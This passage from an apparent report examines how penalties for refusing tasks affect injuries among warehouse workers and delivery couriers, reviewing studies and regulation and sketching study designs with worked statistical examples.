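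The most direct evidence about allocation comes from a trial of job rotation at a warehouse in Washington State in spring 2021. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and musculoskeletal disorders among them fell by 50%. Picking slowed from 300 to 260 items an hour at first but ended up faster than before the trial. The trial covered one site for about three months, so the number of injuries was probably small, and chance could explain much of the fall.

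Regulators haven't settled the dispute. Washington State issued four citations to Amazon over unsafe work in 2021 and 2022, but the agency that heard Amazon's appeal overturned them, and the state planned to appeal that decision. Federal inspectors proposed penalties totalling less than $300,000 for more than 50 violations over two years. In October 2026 a coalition of labour and community groups asked New York's labour department to investigate the company, according to the Teamsters' *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS* (2026). Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* reports that union members at a New York warehouse have since obtained a state investigation, though an investigation doesn't establish that Amazon broke the law.

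### How delivery apps make couriers hurry

For couriers, researchers have mostly asked what makes them take risks. Song and Fielbaum interviewed ten Uber Eats riders in Sydney for a paper published in 2026. The riders described six features of the platform that led them to run red lights, use their phones while riding or ride on footpaths:

- several orders at once
- long waits at restaurants
- competition for the best orders
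- bonuses
- customer ratings
- orders that customers schedule in advance

Competition matters most for refusals, because offers arrive while the rider is moving, and a rider who doesn't look at the phone loses the order. Letting an offer time out is the safest thing to do, so an operator who penalizes it encourages riders to read while cycling. Song and Fielbaum suggest, in The Conversation, that platforms stop sending new orders to riders on the road, or assign them automatically according to settings the rider chose beforehand. They also propose calculating how long a safe trip back to the restaurants should take and offering nothing until that time has passed, so that riders gain nothing by rushing. Riders might object, because they would complete fewer deliveries an hour.

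Ten interviews with riders can show how a rule leads to a risk, but not how often it does or how many injuries resulted.

Hagan-Haynes and colleagues used a larger but less controlled source: 87 posts about driving speed, with 1,970 comments, from Reddit forums for DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats drivers. Some drivers said they sped to keep up their on-time rating, because they could lose benefits or their account if it fell too low. Others said they slowed down because a speeding ticket could also get them deactivated. A few who had switched to hourly pay said they drove more calmly.

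According to the posts, some experienced drivers turned down orders from restaurants that were often late with the food, because the delay would leave them rushing. Refusals that look like a preference for certain restaurants can therefore prevent hurried trips.

Nobody checked whether the people posting were drivers, and Reddit users tend to be young and male. The study was designed to explain speeding, not to measure it or count crashes.

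A few studies measure crashes. According to a review, *Online on-demand delivery services of food and alcohol*, the arrival of delivery apps in 18 Chinese cities was associated with an average of 611 more road incidents and 51 more deaths per city each year. Having more riders on the road would produce some of that increase whatever the software did. Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, reviewed 47 sources and found that most collected data at a single point in time and relied heavily on riders' self-reports. Such studies can show that riders who depend more on the app have more injuries, but not whether changing the app would prevent any.

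### Fining the driver or the platform

Governments can also change how drivers behave by deciding who pays for traffic incidents. *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries* models this as a three-stage game between a government, a platform and its drivers. The government sets penalties for incidents, the platform sets the customer's fee and the drivers' commission, and the drivers decide how to respond.

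In the model, fining drivers doesn't reliably make them safer, because the platform may raise their commission to keep them working, and a higher commission rewards speeding. Fining the platform works better because it then promises longer delivery times, which lets drivers slow down. The best policy for everyone combined is to fine only the platform, as long as the fine isn't so high that the platform stops serving many customers.

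Lower fines for drivers also lead them to accept longer or worse-paid orders. Refusals could therefore fall after a change in traffic law even if the operator's software and the roads stay the same. The model uses data from a Chinese platform as an illustration, but it doesn't measure injuries under different laws. Its penalties are for traffic incidents, so it also doesn't show what happens when a platform penalizes refusals.

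### The missing study

No published study appears to link workers' refusals, or penalties for refusing, to later injuries. Vignola, Baron and colleagues (2023), in *Workers’ Health under Algorithmic Management*, found few studies that measured how management by software affects health. Hagan-Haynes and colleagues say that research on how fear of deactivation affects safety is limited.

The lack of evidence has more to do with access to data than with the difficulty of the analysis. Vignola and colleagues list the data that platforms collect, including acceptances, rejections, locations and travel speeds, to which a platform would only have to add incidents. Outside researchers seldom get such records, and a company that finds a link between its own penalties and injuries might have to explain it in court.

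The simplest version of the study tests whether places that workers refuse for safety reasons go on to have more incidents. The table gives an invented example for a company with 1,000 aisles, ramps and loading bays.

| | Places with a safety refusal in March | Other places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of places | 100 | 900 |
| Tasks completed in April | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Incidents in April | 20 | 60 |
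| Incidents per 10,000 tasks | 10 | 3.3 |

Incidents were three times as frequent at places with refusals, so the refusals were informative, but 60 of the 80 incidents happened at places without any. The operator has to compare incidents per task, since busy places have more of both refusals and accidents. It should also count only refusals that came before the incident. After a worker falls on a ramp, others will refuse to use it, and those refusals did not predict the fall.

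Acting on refusals makes this comparison harder to interpret. If supervisors repaired 80 of the 100 places by the end of March and brought them down to the ordinary rate, the 100 places would have about 9 incidents in April instead of 20. Their overall rate would fall from three times the ordinary rate to 1.4 times. An analyst who didn't know about the repairs might conclude that refusals contain little information, when the repairs they prompted had prevented about 11 incidents. The refusal record therefore needs the date of any repair, and the analyst should count a place as repaired from that date.

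### Following a refused task to the next worker

A refused order has no delivery outcome unless the platform offers it again and another courier delivers it. The platform can then see what happened to the second courier and compare these orders with similar ones that no one refused.

Large platforms could collect enough cases quickly. The Meituan records described earlier contain about 71,000 declined offers from eight days. If one in 10,000 ordinary deliveries injures a courier, 20,000 of them should produce about 2 injuries. If 20,000 deliveries that someone had refused produce 10 injuries, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

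Pay could still explain a link between refusals and injuries. Couriers refuse badly paid orders more often, and the one who accepts may be tired, inexperienced or rushing to make up the money. The analyst should compare orders with the same pay, distance, hour and weather, and look separately at refusals for which the courier gave a safety reason. Even then, the couriers who accept may differ from those who refuse. A careful rider on a good bicycle might deliver safely to an address where the first courier would have been hurt, and the comparison would understate the danger.

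A platform should check refusals only against past records. Offering workers suspected hazards again to collect more data would amount to the same unacceptable experiment as the one with refused lifts.

The analyst can match a refusal to an incident by task number, place and time, without workers' names. For self-employed couriers, the platform has to collect injury reports itself, preferably through an insurer or clinic that doesn't report to whoever controls the couriers' accounts. It should also contact couriers who suddenly stop working, because the most seriously injured won't open the app to answer a survey.

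### Finding the hazards that nobody refused

Injury records show only the hazards that have already hurt someone. To estimate how many hazards workers accept without objecting, the operator has to inspect a random sample of accepted tasks as well as refused ones.

Suppose workers refuse 500 of 10,000 tasks and accept the rest. Before conditions change, inspectors check 200 of the refused tasks and 400 of the accepted ones, without knowing which were refused.

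| | Refused | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 500 | 9,500 |
| Inspected | 200 | 400 |
| Hazardous among those inspected | 40 (20%) | 4 (1%) |
| Estimated hazards among all tasks | 100 | 95 |

Precision is 20%. Recall is 51%, or 100 of an estimated 195 hazards. But the recall estimate is based on only four hazardous tasks found in a sample of 400 accepted tasks. The true rate among accepted tasks could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.5%, or roughly 26 to 240 hazards, so recall could be between 29% and 79%.

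Inspecting more refused tasks would hardly narrow this range. If the inspectors checked 2,000 accepted tasks and found 20 hazards, the range for recall would shrink to roughly 40–63%. If an operator wants to find out what refusals miss but has little time for inspections, it should therefore spend most of that time on accepted tasks. Those inspections will usually find nothing, so they can be hard to justify to a busy manager.

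### Removing a penalty at some sites

To find out whether a penalty for refusing causes injuries, the operator has to remove it somewhere and compare. Amazon's pause in 2020 shows what to avoid, since the company changed several policies within weeks. A better plan is to list the sites, choose half of them at random to drop the penalty first, and leave everything else alone for a year. The effect is then

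(after − before) at sites without the penalty − (after − before) at the other sites

For example, over a year, injuries fall from 60 to 42 at four sites that drop the penalty and from 60 to 54 at four sites that keep it. The first group's injuries would probably have fallen by 6 anyway, so the estimated effect of dropping the penalty is 12 fewer injuries rather than 18.

Even the estimate of 12 could be due to chance. The standard deviation of a count of rare, independent events is about the square root of the count, so an estimate that combines these four counts has a standard deviation of √(60 + 42 + 60 + 54), or about 15, which is larger than the estimate itself.

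Removing the penalty for refusing may also make workers more willing to report injuries, so recorded injuries could rise while actual injuries fall. The operator should look separately at injuries that are hard to hide, such as fractures and anything that needs an ambulance. If recorded minor injuries rise while fractures fall, the most likely explanation is better reporting.

Keeping the penalty at some sites may be unfair to workers there, who may be accepting dangerous tasks they would otherwise refuse. The exemption for safety refusals should therefore apply everywhere from the start. The trial can test the effect of the remaining penalties, such as the one for declining badly paid orders, which may still deter workers from reporting hazards.

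### How many injuries a comparison needs

A single site rarely has enough injuries to show whether a change worked. A warehouse with 500 workers and 3 injuries per 100 workers a year, somewhat below the national rate, would average 15 injuries a year, with a standard deviation of about 4.

If a warehouse's injuries fall from 15 one year to 8 the next, the drop may be due to chance rather than the new software. Among 100 warehouses with an expected 15 injuries a year, about four would have 8 or fewer in a given year even if nothing had changed. But the safety manager knows only that last year's count was 15, and the expected number may be different. Allowing for that uncertainty, the chance of a fall from 15 to 8 or fewer without any improvement is about one in ten. For a fall to 7 or fewer, it is about one in 15.

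Companies make this worse when they try new software at sites where injuries have just been unusually high. A site that normally has 15 injuries a year but had 22 last year will probably have fewer next year even if nothing changes. Choosing sites at random avoids this problem.

The table shows roughly how many sites of this size an operator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, with a year of data before the change and a year after it. The last column includes an equal number of sites without the change.

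| Real fall in injuries | Sites, comparing only before and after | Sites, with a comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3 or 4 | about 12 |
| 20% | about 24 | about 90 |

The second row is probably the realistic one, because many injuries have nothing to do with an instruction that somebody could have refused. If 3 of the 15 injuries a year come from wrong assignments, correcting all those assignments reduces injuries by only 20%. The figures also assume that nothing else changes the injury rate from one year to the next, so a real trial would need more sites.

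Few operators have 90 similar warehouses. Those with fewer can run the trial for longer, or count events that happen more often than injuries, such as near misses. If there were ten near misses for every injury, a site would have about 150 near misses a year, and comparing counts before and after at two or three sites could be enough to detect a 20% fall.

Near-miss reports depend on trust even more than injury reports do. If the operator removes a penalty, workers may report more near misses even though fewer happen.

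Automatic measurements can catch some incidents that workers don't report. A forklift can record sudden braking, and a phone can detect a hard stop or a fall from a bicycle. But they miss most strained backs and threats from customers, and workers may object to more tracking. Where sensors don't work, random inspections are the best substitute.
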